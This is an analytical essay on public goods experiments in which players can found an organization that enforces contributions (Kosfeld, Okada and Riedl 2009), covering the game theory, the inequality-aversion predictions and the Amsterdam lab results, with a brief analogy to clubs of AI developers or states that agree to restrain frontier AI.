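# Who will found an organization that enforces contributions? Public goods experiments and frontier AI restraint clubs

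## What problem do the subjects face?

A public goods game is a laboratory experiment on cooperation. Each player in a group receives the same number of points and splits them between a private account, which benefits only that player, and a common project, which pays everyone in the group equally, whether they contributed or not. The experimenter sets the payoffs so that the group does best if everyone puts everything into the project, while each player does best by putting in nothing. Players free-ride when they keep their points and still benefit from what others contribute. Many real problems are roughly similar, such as those of fishermen who share a fishing ground, farmers who share an irrigation canal, and countries that share an atmosphere.

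*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) added a step before the game, in which players could found an organization that makes its own members contribute and has no power over anyone else. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl had international agreements in mind, among other things, and mention the EU Stability and Growth Pact and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, from which the United States withdrew in 2001. A frontier AI restraint club is a group of AI developers or states that bind themselves to limit or slow the most advanced AI development, while others may stay outside. Such a club would be similar, at least insofar as the outsiders shared in the safety it produced.

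### Four players with 20 points each

In one version of their game, each of four players starts with 20 points, and every point anyone puts into the project returns 0.4 points to each player. This 0.4 is the marginal per capita return (MPCR). A contributed point earns the group 1.6 points, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, a loss of 0.6.

If all four give everything, the project holds 80 points and each player earns 32. If nobody gives, each keeps his 20. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three earn 24 each, and the fourth earns the same 24 plus the 20 he kept, for a total of 44.

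| Other players who give all 20 points | You earn, if you give 20 | You earn, if you give 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 |
| One | 16 | 28 |
| Two | 24 | 36 |
| Three | 32 | 44 |

In every row, the player earns 12 more points by keeping his endowment, so he doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Since all four players are in the same position, they end up with 20 points each if they care only about their own points, when they could have had 32.

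The dilemma exists only if the MPCR is below 1 and above one divided by the number of players, which is 0.25 here. At 1 or more, a player would lose nothing by contributing, and at 0.25 or less, the group as a whole would gain nothing. Between those limits, a contributor loses less per point as the MPCR rises. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version with an MPCR of 0.65, where a player who contributes a point loses 0.35 points on net and the group receives 2.6 in total.

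Real subjects cooperate more than purely selfish players would, but their cooperation is highly fragile when no rules support it, as the economist Özgür Gürerk notes in his review of the earlier experiments (*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, doctoral thesis, 2007).

### Enforcement, and who sets it up

An authority that punishes free-riding removes the problem. A player gains 0.6 points for each point he withholds, so any larger fine per point makes full contribution his best choice. In the model of Kosfeld and colleagues, the fine is harsher than necessary, since a member who keeps 20 points loses 20. The authority could be a policeman, a court or an arbitration board like those that trade unions and employers' associations run for their members.

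That answer works well if somebody outside the group imposes the authority, but often nobody can. There was no world government to force the Kyoto Protocol on the United States, for example. In such cases, the people with the problem have to create the enforcer themselves and agree to obey it. But a working enforcer is itself something like a public good, because if it makes enough people contribute, everybody benefits, including those who never agreed to obey it. So everyone wants the enforcer to exist but would rather others founded it. This is the second-order free-rider problem, which Kosfeld and colleagues trace to a 1980 paper by Pamela Oliver.

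Players can free-ride in two ways. If they have to fine each other at their own expense, a player can contribute faithfully but leave the fining to others. A player can also stay out of the organization and still enjoy what its members provide. Kosfeld and colleagues set the fining problem aside by assuming a central authority that punishes reliably, so the players only have to settle who joins.

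The difficulty also appears in experiments. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019), in *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*, surveyed 38 experiments in which players have a say in their own rules. Almost all the rules raised cooperation once they were in force, but players did not always adopt them. The survey lists the cost of the rules and the remaining temptation to free-ride among the main obstacles to adoption.

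### Volunteer, vote, contribute

The founding game has three stages. In the first, all players say at the same time, without consulting each other, whether they are willing to join an organization whose members must contribute their whole endowment. Those who say yes are the volunteers (the papers call them participants).

The players then learn how many volunteered, and the volunteers vote on whether to go ahead. The vote must be unanimous, so a single "no" stops the organization. Players who did not volunteer cannot vote or join at this stage.

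Finally, the subjects make their contributions. If the vote succeeded, the volunteers become members and must give all 20 points, while the outsiders, who know the organization's size, choose how much to give. If the vote failed, everyone, including the former volunteers, chooses how much to give.

In the laboratory version, the instructions asked subjects whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute their full endowment, without using the words "organization" or "institution." The computer contributed members' points for them, so they did not face a fine. The experiment therefore tested whether people will found the organization, not whether they would obey it afterwards. Running the organization cost 2 points in total, which the members split.

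Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara volunteer and Dan does not. If all three vote yes, they have founded a partial organization, one with at least one outsider. Each of them earns 24 points minus a third of the running cost, or about 23.3. If Dan contributes nothing, he earns 44. If Clara votes no and everybody then keeps their points, all four earn 20. Her veto lowers her own, Anna's and Ben's earnings by a little over 3 points each, and Dan's by 24.

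Dan's better choice depends on what he expects the other three to do. Joining to make a grand organization (one that every player in the group joins) earns him 31.5. Staying out earns him 44 if the others go ahead without him, but only 20 if they refuse. So the threat of a "no" vote could persuade him to join. But once he has stayed out, Anna, Ben and Clara earn less by carrying out the threat than by going ahead. The experiment was designed to find out whether they carry it out anyway.

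The vote also protects volunteers. Players see how many people have volunteered before they commit, and they can refuse, so nobody can end up as the only member, paying 20 points into a project that returns him 8. A player can therefore volunteer, find that only one other person has, and vote the organization down at no loss.

Kosfeld and colleagues concede that real negotiations are much messier, with parties bargaining in several rounds, in pairs as well as all together, and revising what they expect of each other as they go. They defend the simple version on the grounds that it allows exact predictions and still keeps two features of real bargaining, that people build institutions step by step and that they learn who else is interested before they sign. That seems fair, but the simple version leaves out a move that diplomats often make. Within a round, Anna cannot go back to Dan after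 the count and offer to proceed if he joins.

### Okada's earlier model

The founding game extends a model that Akira Okada, one of the three authors, had published sixteen years earlier in *The possibility of cooperation in an n-person prisoners' dilemma with institutional arrangements* (1993). In that model, self-interested individuals freely negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce cooperation before anyone acts. In the solution, each individual's probability of taking part in the negotiations falls steadily as the group grows, and approaches zero in very large groups. An agency could still form, since many small chances can produce a handful of participants, but the result was an early reason to worry about group size.

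Okada returned to the idea several times. *Social Development Promoted by Cooperation* (Okada 1999) has much the same three stages as the 2009 game and shows one way to choose an enforcement agent. A lottery picks one of the participants, who drops out of the underlying game, and the others pay him a wage and share the remaining costs. All participants must approve the punishment, wage and cost-sharing as a package before it takes effect. The package binds only participants, so everyone else can free-ride. The game takes place in a society that lasts for many generations, each of which inherits the stock of public goods, such as infrastructure or a clean environment, that its predecessors left. If no generation organizes, the stock runs down to nothing.

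### Two neighbouring kinds of experiment

Most other experiments that let subjects choose their own rules leave out the problem that people can stay out of a rule and still benefit from it, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that groups will readily set up enforcement. Dannenberg and Gallier sort the experiments by whether a rule binds the whole group or only the individuals who chose it, and by whether contributions benefit everyone or only a subgroup. In the founding game, the rule binds only those who choose it and the benefits reach everyone. Dannenberg and Gallier's real-world example of this combination is a treaty to protect endangered species or the climate, which some states join while others stay out and still benefit.

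In the largest family of studies, the group votes on a rule that binds everyone. In a 2010 experiment that the survey describes, Matthias Sutter and colleagues had groups of four choose between a plain public goods game, one in which players could punish each other, and one in which they could reward each other. Voting was optional and cost money, and it continued until the voters agreed unanimously. The outcome then applied to the whole group for all ten rounds. In a later experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, groups of six voted on a fine for uncooperative behaviour, and in some sessions one randomly chosen player's vote decided for all six.

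Sutter's experiment also uses unanimity, but its decision covers the whole group, whereas a player in the founding game can stay out. If Anna, Ben, Clara and Dan voted on a rule forcing all four to contribute, even a selfish Dan would vote yes, because he would earn about 32 points with the rule and 20 without it. He could no longer earn 44 points by staying out while the others contributed.

The other family lets players move between communities with different rules. The best-known example is an experiment that Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006, which is also the first chapter of Gürerk's thesis. Groups of twelve played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between a community without sanctions and one where members could see what the others had contributed and then pay to reward or punish them. Each token spent on a reward gave the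 recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. Most players avoided the sanctioning community at first. A minority of strong cooperators joined it, contributed heavily and punished free-riders hard. This was expensive for a while but eventually made their community the more profitable one, and other players joined. By the last round, 93 percent of the players were in it, contributing an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens.

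That result came from only 84 people in one laboratory, but it has held up fairly well. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the original software and instructions on 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. To count as a replication, a laboratory's final round had to show at least 75 percent of participants in the sanctioning community, with higher contributions and higher profits there. Five of the seven laboratories met all three criteria. In Oxford only 64 percent of participants chose sanctions, and the gain in profit was too small to be statistically reliable. In Warsaw 83 percent chose sanctions, but the difference in profit was again unreliable. Contributions were higher under sanctions in all seven laboratories. The pandemic prevented planned sessions in New York, Santiago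 de Chile and Abu Dhabi, so the evidence is European.

Kosfeld and colleagues remark that designs like these basically eliminate the second-order free-rider problem. This is a little too strong about punishing, since, as Gürerk points out, a member of the sanctioning community who contributes but never punishes does better than one who does both. But they are right about joining. In the 2006 experiment, the project multiplies the tokens by 1.6 and divides them only among players in the same community, so a player who leaves for the community without sanctions gives up the sanctioned project's returns.

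Players therefore have opposite incentives in the two settings. In the last round of the 2006 experiment, players earned about 51 tokens inside the sanctioning community and about 42 outside it, so the comparison gave them a reason to move in. In the founding game, members of a three-member organization earn 23.3 points and players outside it earn 44, so the comparison favors staying out.

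## Which organizations does theory predict?

Staying out benefits a player only if the others still form the organization. Kosfeld and colleagues worked out what happens when every player takes this into account, first for players who care only about their own points and then for players who also dislike inequality.

### What members and outsiders earn

Call the number of players n, the endowment w, the MPCR a, the number of members s and the cost of running the organization c. A selfish outsider contributes nothing, so the project holds only the members' s·w points and pays every player a·s·w. Members have given up their endowments and also split the running cost. So:

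- a member earns a·s·w − c/s
- an outsider earns w + a·s·w
- everyone earns w if the players found nothing, since nobody then contributes

The table shows the earnings in both versions of the 2009 game, with four players, 20 points each and a running cost of 2.

| Members | Member earns (MPCR 0.4) | Outsider earns (MPCR 0.4) | Member earns (MPCR 0.65) | Outsider earns (MPCR 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
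| None | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| One | 6 | 28 | 11 | 33 |
| Two | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| Three | 23.33 | 44 | 38.33 | 59 |
| Four | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

The smallest profitable size, s*, is the smallest s at which a·s·w − c/s is greater than w, where w is 20. A lone member always loses, so s* is at least 2. With an MPCR of 0.4, two members would earn only 15 each and three would earn 23.33, so s* is 3. With an MPCR of 0.65, two members already earn 25 each, so s* is 2. The running cost is too small to affect either answer. Without it, s would only have to exceed 1/a, which is 2.5 at the lower MPCR and about 1.5 at the higher one.

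An outsider earns w + c/s more than a member, regardless of the MPCR. With three members, the outsider earns 20.67 points more than each member in both versions. A higher MPCR therefore makes membership more profitable without narrowing the gap.

"Profitable" here means compared with a group in which nobody contributes. If the four players instead expected each other to contribute 5 points each without an organization, they would earn 23 each at an MPCR of 0.4, and a three-member organization would give each member only a third of a point more.

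### Working backwards from the last stage

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only his own. Kosfeld and colleagues look for subgame perfect equilibria, in which this must also be true from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This rules out plans that include a move the player would not want to make when the time came. These equilibria can be found by starting at the last stage and working backwards.

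In the last stage, members contribute everything and selfish outsiders contribute nothing.

When the MPCR is 0.4 and Anna, Ben and Clara volunteer, three yes votes are an equilibrium, because any of them would lose 3.33 points by switching to no. Three no votes are also an equilibrium, because none of them can create the organization by switching to yes alone. With only two volunteers, two yes votes are not an equilibrium, because each volunteer would earn 15 points and could get 20 by voting no.

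Players' choices in the first stage depend on how they expect the vote to go. Suppose everybody expects the volunteers to approve an organization of one particular size, at least s*, and to reject any other. If exactly that many players volunteer, none of them wants to withdraw, because the others would then reject the organization and his payoff would fall back to 20. No outsider wants to volunteer either, because the volunteers would then reject the organization he is free-riding on.

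Under Proposition 1, an organization of any size from s* up to the whole group can form in equilibrium, and no smaller one can. For any number of volunteers, there is also an equilibrium in which they vote down every proposal. So the possible sizes are zero, three and four at an MPCR of 0.4, and zero, two, three and four at 0.65. This is a weak prediction, because it excludes only organizations that would lose their members money.

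The theory also doesn't predict who joins. At an MPCR of 0.4, any of the four players could be the one outsider, and all of them would like to be. At 0.65, any of the six possible pairs could be the members. Since the players volunteer simultaneously and can't talk, there could easily be too many volunteers or too few. Kosfeld and colleagues mention an equilibrium in which players volunteer at random with a fixed probability and then found any profitable organization. With the payoffs in the table, that probability is 44 percent at an MPCR of 0.4, and an organization would form about 23 percent of the time. At 0.65 the probability is 36 percent, and an organization would form about 45 percent of the time.

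### Why selfish players should stop at s*

Kosfeld and colleagues narrow the possibilities by considering only strict equilibria, in which each player's choice is better for him than any alternative. In an ordinary equilibrium, his choice may be only as good as an alternative. Three no votes are not a strict equilibrium, because Clara would do just as well by voting yes. In a strict equilibrium, therefore, the volunteers approve every organization with at least s* members, and everyone knows in advance that they will.

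With an MPCR of 0.65, the first stage then goes as follows:

- If all four volunteer, each earns 51.5. Dan can withdraw, the other three will still go ahead because 38.33 is better than 20, and Dan will earn 59. So four is too many.
- If three volunteer, each earns 38.33. Clara can withdraw, Anna and Ben will still go ahead, and Clara will earn 46. So three is too many.
- If two volunteer, each earns 25. If Ben withdraws, Anna is alone and votes no, and Ben earns 20, so he stays. Clara and Dan earn 46 and would drop to 38.33 if either of them joined, so they stay out.
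- If only Anna volunteers, any of the others can raise his earnings from 20 to 25 by joining her, so one is too few.

If nobody volunteers, a single player changes nothing by volunteering, so this is an equilibrium but not a strict one. Requiring a strict equilibrium therefore leaves the organization with two members.

At an MPCR of 0.4, the unravelling stops one step earlier, at three members. Leaving the four-member organization raises a player's payoff from 31.5 to 44, but leaving the three-member organization lowers it from 23.33 to 20. In general, a strict equilibrium has exactly s* members (Proposition 2). Each member is indispensable, so none can leave and still benefit from the others' contributions.

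Oddly, theory predicts a smaller organization when the project is more productive, because the organization needs fewer members to be profitable. At an MPCR of 0.4, the four players together earn 80 points with no organization, 114 with three members and 126 with four. The strict equilibrium has three members, so the players gain 34 of a possible 46 points. At 0.65, they earn 80 points with no organization, 142 with two members and 206 with four. The strict equilibrium has two members, so they gain 62 of a possible 126 points, or about half.

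In treaty theory, the same condition is called internal stability, meaning that no signatory would gain by leaving. Barrett (1994) used this idea in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and found that environmental treaties that no third party can enforce may hold together only a small group of signatories. The "self-enforcing" in his title refers to membership in the treaty. It doesn't mean that the signatories will keep their promises, as McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) point out in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*.

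The 2009 article's definition of "strict" covers every stage game, including those that play never reaches. Taken literally, this is too demanding at an MPCR of 0.4. If only two players volunteer, their organization would lose them points, and a single no vote stops it. The other volunteer can then vote either way, so neither outcome is strict. Detemple and Kosfeld (2023), in *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation*, apply the test only to the stages that players reach. That seems too weak, because it allows threats that nobody has to carry out, and the grand organization would then qualify as well. The proof needs volunteers to approve any organization that raises their payoff and reject any that doesn't. I think this assumption is reasonable for players who want only points, but Proposition 2 depends on it entirely.

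### The threat behind the grand organization

The grand organization gives the group its highest total payoff, everyone earns the same, and nobody free-rides. It also fits what James Buchanan and Roger Congleton call the generality principle, that political choices should treat everyone equally. It is an equilibrium by Proposition 1, but only the threat of a "no" vote sustains it. Kosfeld and colleagues call this threat a disciplinary strategy in their 2006 working paper.

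If Dan stays out anyway, the threat does not look credible. When Clara votes, her choice makes no difference if Anna or Ben votes no. If both vote yes, she earns 3.33 points more by voting yes too, at an MPCR of 0.4. Voting yes is never worse for her and sometimes better, so game theorists call voting no "weakly dominated". At an MPCR of 0.65, voting no could lower her earnings by 18.33 points. Dan can work this out too, so he has good reason to stay out.

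Subgame perfection normally rules out empty threats like this one, but it fails to do so here because of the unanimity rule. If all three volunteers vote no, none of them could change the outcome by voting yes instead. But a volunteer who sees any chance that the other two will vote yes should vote yes.

Repeating the game makes the prediction even less specific. The subjects in Amsterdam played 20 rounds in the same groups, and the working paper proves that when selfish players repeat the game a known number of times, any sequence of possible organization sizes can be an equilibrium. Four players with an MPCR of 0.4 could take turns being the outsider, found the grand organization every round, or found no organization in any of the 20 rounds.

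### Players who dislike inequality

So far the players have cared only about their own points. If Clara also hates to see Dan earn 44 while she earns 23.33, she may want to vote no, and the threat stops being a bluff. Kosfeld and colleagues use a model of inequality aversion that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, mainly because it is simple to work with. (Whether it is the right account of why people vote no is a separate question.) A player who earns u points has a utility of

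U = u − α · (1/(n−1)) · Σ max(uⱼ − u, 0) − β · (1/(n−1)) · Σ max(u − uⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players j and uⱼ is what player j earns. The first sum adds up how far the others are ahead of him, and the second how far he is ahead of them. Both are divided by the number of other players. So α measures how much he minds being behind, and β how much he minds being ahead. The model assumes that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no greater than α.

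In a three-member organization, Anna, Ben and Clara earn the same, and Dan is 20.67 points ahead. Clara divides this by the three other players and gets 6.89, so the inequality costs her 6.89α. At an MPCR of 0.4, the organization pays her 3.33 points more than nothing would. She votes no if 6.89α is greater than 3.33, which means if α is above 0.48. Kosfeld and colleagues call this threshold α̃, and the general formula is

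α̃ = [(n−1)² · ((n−1)a − 1) · w − (n−1) · c] / [(n−1) · w + c]

At an MPCR of 0.4, the threshold is 30/62, or 0.48, which matches the article. At 0.65 it is 165/62, or 2.66, but the article mistakenly prints 2.23, the value for an MPCR of 0.6 (138/62). The working paper labels the 0.65 treatment "IF60" in a few places, so perhaps the three economists had planned to use 0.6 and never updated the number, though that is a guess. Their argument still holds because it requires only that the threshold rise with the MPCR, and it rises more steeply with the correct figure. But estimating how many real people would vote no at 0.65 requires the correct figure.

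At the lower threshold, an α of 0.48, each point of Dan's lead bothers Clara as much as losing 0.16 points of her own. At the higher threshold, an α of 2.66, it bothers her as much as losing 0.89 points. With an MPCR of 0.65, she would have to mind his lead that much before she gave up 18.33 points to stop him.

Weaker inequality aversion can make the organization larger while still leaving one player outside. In a two-member organization at 0.65, each member earns 5 points more than with no organization, but 21 points less than each of the two outsiders. A player with an α above 0.36 would refuse it. If all four players had an α of 1, they would refuse a two-member organization but accept a three-member one. The argument for selfish players would then apply with three in place of two, so three players would join and the fourth would free-ride.

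### How many objectors it takes

Proposition 3 covers groups in which nobody dislikes being ahead enough to contribute as an outsider. An outsider who contributes a point loses 1 − a and reduces his lead over each of the others by one point. So he keeps his points if β, his dislike of being ahead, is below 1 − a, which is 0.6 in one version and 0.35 in the other.

In such a group, the grand organization is a strict equilibrium if and only if at least two players have an α above α̃. One is not enough, because that player might be the one who leaves. Suppose Clara is the only one who would vote against a three-member organization. She blocks it if Dan stays out, but if she stays out herself, the other three go ahead and she earns more by free-riding. With two such players, at least one remains to object whoever leaves.

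If at least three of the four players are objectors, the grand organization is the only one that can form in equilibrium. Two objectors are enough at an MPCR of 0.4, because every three-member organization would include at least one of them and a two-member organization would lose money. At 0.65, two might not be enough, because the other two players could found a profitable two-member organization without them if neither has an α above 0.36. In all these cases, the players may also found nothing, since even the grand organization fails if everyone expects everyone else to vote no.

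Proposition 4 covers groups in which some players dislike being ahead enough to contribute even as outsiders. Suppose Dan is such a player. If he stays out and gives all his points anyway, the others have little reason to vote no, so the threat of a no vote no longer keeps him in. He saves only his half-point share of the running cost and ends up 0.67 points ahead of each member, so he prefers to join only if 0.67β is greater than 0.5, or β is above 0.75. In general, the grand organization is a strict equilibrium if at least two players have an α above α̃ and every player like Dan has a β above 1 − 1/n. If all the players are like Dan, only the condition on β matters.

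It is a little worrying that so much depends on who pays a fee of 2 points. Detemple and Kosfeld charge each member a fixed fee of 1 point, however many members there are. A player like Dan then always saves 1 point by staying out, and his discomfort at being 1 point ahead of the others can never exceed that saving. For the grand organization to be strict in a group of four with one such player, two players would need an α above 39, which is absurd. But Dan's staying out hardly matters in practice, because everyone still contributes everything and he only avoids the fee.

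### Larger groups

In the 2009 formulas, a member's earnings depend on the number of members, not on the size of the group. With an MPCR of 0.4, s* is 3 in a group of four and would still be 3 in a group of 400, where three members would contribute and 397 free-riders would earn 44 points each.

In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), Detemple and Kosfeld avoid this by lowering the MPCR as the group grows. They set it at 2.4 divided by the number of players, and each player starts with 10 points. Whether an organization is profitable then depends only on the share of the group that belongs to it. The smallest profitable organization has two members in a group of four, four in a group of eight and six in a group of twelve. If players cared only about their own points, half the group should join whatever its size, so something else must explain any difference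 between small and large groups.

Inequality aversion could make a difference in either direction. The α a player needs to reject an organization with a single outsider rises from 1.91 in a group of four to 6.36 in a group of eight and 11 in a group of twelve. A lone free-rider counts for less among eleven other people than among three, and an organization with eleven members pays each of them more. People in larger groups should therefore tolerate one free-rider more readily. Some other experiments suggest that people care less about inequality when their decisions affect more people, which would have the same effect.

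On the other hand, the vote has to be unanimous, and a larger organization gives more people the chance to block it. Suppose one person in ten would vote against any organization with an outsider, whatever its size. Three volunteers would then all vote yes 73 percent of the time, seven volunteers 48 percent, and eleven volunteers 31 percent.

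## What did the 2009 experiment find?

In theory, selfish players should found the smallest profitable organization, and players who dislike inequality strongly enough should hold out for the grand one. Kosfeld and colleagues tested these predictions by running the founding game at the CREED laboratory of the University of Amsterdam, and reported the results in the *American Economic Review*.

### The design

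The founding game had two versions, IF40 and IF65, with IF for "institution formation" and the number for the MPCR (0.4 or 0.65). In each version, 44 subjects formed 11 groups of four. In two control treatments, PG40 and PG65, subjects played the plain public goods game with the same payoffs and could not found an organization. PG40 had 40 subjects in ten groups, and PG65 had 36 in nine. Each subject took part in only one treatment. The groups stayed together for all 20 rounds, so subjects could react to what their group had done before. A session took about two hours, and the average subject earned €23.90 (about $25).

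After deciding whether to volunteer, each player also estimated how likely each possible number of volunteers was. Players were paid for these guesses under a quadratic scoring rule, which means a player expects to earn the most by reporting what he really believes. The guesses matter because a group could aim for an organization of three, end up with four volunteers by accident, and look as if it had wanted everyone to join.

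Because the computer contributed the members' points for them, subjects may have found the organization more attractive, or easier to understand, than a real one with fines. Kosfeld and colleagues checked this with another 52 subjects in a treatment called IF40+, where members chose their own contributions and paid a fine if they held anything back. Subjects learned more slowly in this more complicated treatment, but the results did not otherwise differ significantly from those of IF40. This is reassuring about the use of automatic contributions, but only at the lower MPCR and only for an enforcer who never fails to punish.

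### How often groups founded an organization

Every group had at least one volunteer in every round, except in four rounds of IF65. Subjects volunteered 83 percent of the time in IF40 and 76 percent of the time in IF65, but the votes often failed. Groups in IF40 founded 95 organizations in 220 attempts, and those in IF65 founded 132 in 216. The table breaks these figures down by the number of volunteers.

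| Volunteers | Founded in IF40 | Founded in IF65 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 of 7 (0%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Two | 1 of 34 (3%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Three | 15 of 65 (23%) | 22 of 59 (37%) |
| Four | 79 of 114 (69%) | 90 of 99 (91%) |
| Total | 95 of 220 (43%) | 132 of 216 (61%) |

In IF40, 79 of the 95 organizations (83 percent) included all four players, and in IF65, 90 of the 132 (68 percent) did. Subjects founded an organization smaller than s* (three members in IF40 and two in IF65) only once in IF40 and five times in IF65. In each of those five cases, a single player bound himself while the other three remained free.

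So s* is a good lower limit on an organization's size but a poor forecast of it. Groups founded organizations of exactly that size 30 times out of 227. Volunteers also voted down 112 (68 percent) of the 164 partial organizations that would have been profitable for their members. Selfish players would have approved all of them.

The difference between 43 and 61 percent is not statistically reliable, although it looks large. The players in a group influence each other for 20 rounds, so Kosfeld and colleagues rightly treat each group as a single observation, which leaves 11 observations in each treatment. With so few, one or two stubborn groups can change an average a lot.

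### Did they get four volunteers by accident?

The guesses suggest not. Averaged over all rounds, volunteers in IF40 thought there was a 65 percent chance that all four players would volunteer and a 22 percent chance that exactly three would. In IF65 they thought there was a 61 percent chance of four volunteers and only a 12 percent chance of two, the number that selfish players should aim for. Volunteers were already fairly hopeful in the first round, when they thought there was about a 40 percent chance that all four would volunteer. By the last round this had risen to 74 percent in IF40 and 71 percent in IF65.

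The guesses were also quite accurate. Most volunteers expected a grand organization, and most got the chance to vote on one. In IF40, 63 percent of volunteers were in a group where everyone had volunteered, and in IF65, 59 percent were.

The players who stayed out had different expectations, according to the fuller figures in the working paper by Kosfeld and colleagues. In the first round, they saw a more than 40 percent chance that nobody else would volunteer. Over all rounds of IF65, they put that chance at 23 percent, although it happened to them only 8 percent of the time. They saw just an 18 percent chance that all three others would volunteer. Some were no doubt hoping to free-ride, but many seem to have stayed out because they expected the attempt to fail. That is a different problem from greed, and perhaps easier to fix.

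### What happened over the 20 rounds

Subjects founded few organizations at first. In IF40, one or two of the 11 groups had an organization in the opening rounds, but eight did in rounds 18 and 19. In IF65, four groups founded one in the first two rounds, and by round 19 all 11 had. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the growth entirely to grand organizations, since the number of partial organizations showed no significant trend.

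Subjects also had to learn to vote for the grand organization. In the first ten rounds of IF40, groups with four volunteers approved it only 25 times out of 51. They approved it 54 times out of 63 in the last ten rounds, and 30 times out of 32 in the last five. The early "no" votes could not have been protests against free-riding, because all four players had volunteered. Rejecting the organization also lost each player a guaranteed 31.5 points. Some subjects probably did not yet understand what they were voting on, or thought they could manage without the organization. If so, some of the early votes against partial organizations may also have been mistakes.

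The last five rounds are therefore more informative about experienced players. Each treatment had 55 chances to found an organization in those rounds (11 groups times five rounds), and the article's percentages imply the following counts.

| Outcome in rounds 16 to 20 | IF40 | IF65 |
|---|---|---|
| Grand organization | 30 | 27 |
| Partial organization | 5 | 18 |
| No organization | 20 | 10 |

Experienced players in IF40 largely fit the all-or-nothing description. At least one player stayed out in 23 of the 55 cases, and the others formed the organization anyway in only five of those 23.

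In IF65, at least one player stayed out in 25 cases, and the others founded an organization anyway in 18 of them (72 percent). In the first 15 rounds, they had done so in 24 of 96 cases (25 percent). So groups usually refused a partial organization at first, but usually accepted one when the project was more productive. The number of partial organizations did not change much because everyone joined in more and more groups, which left fewer occasions to found a partial one. In round 19, six groups had grand organizations and the other five had partial ones.

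The article's headline rate of 37 percent for three volunteers in IF65 is an average that hides this change. The 18 cases probably come from only five or six groups that got used to the arrangement, so they are not independent and are too little evidence to conclude that people generally learn to tolerate free-riders. Still, subjects in IF65 did not keep refusing to the end.

In IF65, the number of organizations fell from 11 in round 19 to six in round 20, the last round, and the number of grand organizations fell from six to three. The working paper reports that this drop is statistically significant, while a smaller one in IF40 is not. In their introduction, Kosfeld and colleagues write that 70 to 100 percent of groups had an organization "by the final rounds", which is true of rounds 18 and 19 but not of the last round of IF65. The prospect of playing again seems to have partly held the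 organizations together.

### Did refusing bring the outsider in?

When a group plays repeatedly, its members can vote against founding an organization to pressure an outsider to join. The working paper follows four groups, two from each treatment, that founded the grand organization most of the time. None founded an organization in the first three rounds, but each began founding grand organizations between rounds 4 and 8 and kept doing so for at least four rounds. Then one player in each group stopped volunteering, and the other three voted down the three-member organization and sharply cut their own contributions. In three of the groups, the player came back and the grand organization returned in the following round. In the fourth, the player first stayed out in round 20, when no rounds remained in which the others could influence him.

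These groups show that the threat can work, but Kosfeld and colleagues picked them as examples, so they aren't evidence of how often it does. Across all groups, players in rounds without an organization still gave some points and earned an average of about 22.5 points each in IF40 and 33.6 in IF65. For a rough calculation, suppose that Dan's three fellow players have volunteered and that he earns that average whenever the vote fails.

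- In IF40, he can expect about 28.7 points if he joins them. If he stays out and gives nothing, they go ahead 23 percent of the time, and he can expect about 27.5.
- In IF65, he can expect about 49.9 points if he joins and 43.1 if he stays out.

On average, the refusals were frequent enough to make joining the better choice, though only barely in IF40. The margin in IF40 widened later, because groups learned to approve the grand organization while still refusing most partial ones. In IF65 the margin probably shrank, because Dan has no reason to join volunteers who will go ahead without him.

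The refusals also reduced the volunteers' earnings, but in IF65 by less than the 18.3 points that the theory assumes. People still contributed after a failed vote, and outsiders gave an average of 5.4 points in IF40 and 10.1 in IF65, slightly more than when there was no organization. Allowing for both, each of the three volunteers lost about 3 points from a "no" vote in IF40 and about 11 in IF65.

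An outsider who gives 10 of his 20 points is also only about 10 points ahead of the members rather than 20. But very few people were in this position, and the IF40 average comes from only 17 decisions.

### Did the groups end up better off?

The control treatments are the baseline for comparison. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain that a group achieves. It is 0 percent if nobody contributes and 100 percent if everyone contributes everything without paying for an organization. A grand organization, which costs 2 points, reaches 96 percent in IF40 and 98 percent in IF65.

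| | IF40 | PG40 | IF65 | PG65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (of 20) | 10.6 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| Efficiency, all rounds | 51% | 25% | 70% | 62% |
| Efficiency, last six rounds | 62% | 9% | 77% | 52% |

At the lower MPCR, the chance to found an organization doubled contributions, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. Without it, contributions fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last, as they usually do in these games. With it, they rose from 9.8 points to a peak of 15.3 in round 18, then dropped to 11 in the last round.

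Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that founding an organization raises contributions. The evidence for this is solid at the lower MPCR but much weaker at the higher one, where the conclusion is only plausible. Subjects in PG65 cooperated well without any organization, and PG65 and IF65 did not differ reliably for the first 14 rounds. Contributions in PG65 then fell to 7.1 by the last round, while those in IF65 never fell below 12.7. The difference in contributions for rounds 15 to 20 has a p-value of 0.10, which is suggestive at best. Over all rounds, the p-values are 0.48 for contributions and 0.47 for efficiency, so differences this large would occur about half the time by chance alone.

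Failed votes may also reduce voluntary contributions. In IF40, groups without an organization gave an average of 4.2 points, close to the 5.0 of the control groups. In IF65, they gave 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 in PG65 (p = 0.07). A failed attempt may make people less willing to cooperate voluntarily, or the groups that kept failing to agree may have contained less cooperative people to begin with. The comparison can't separate these explanations because groups weren't randomly assigned to fail.

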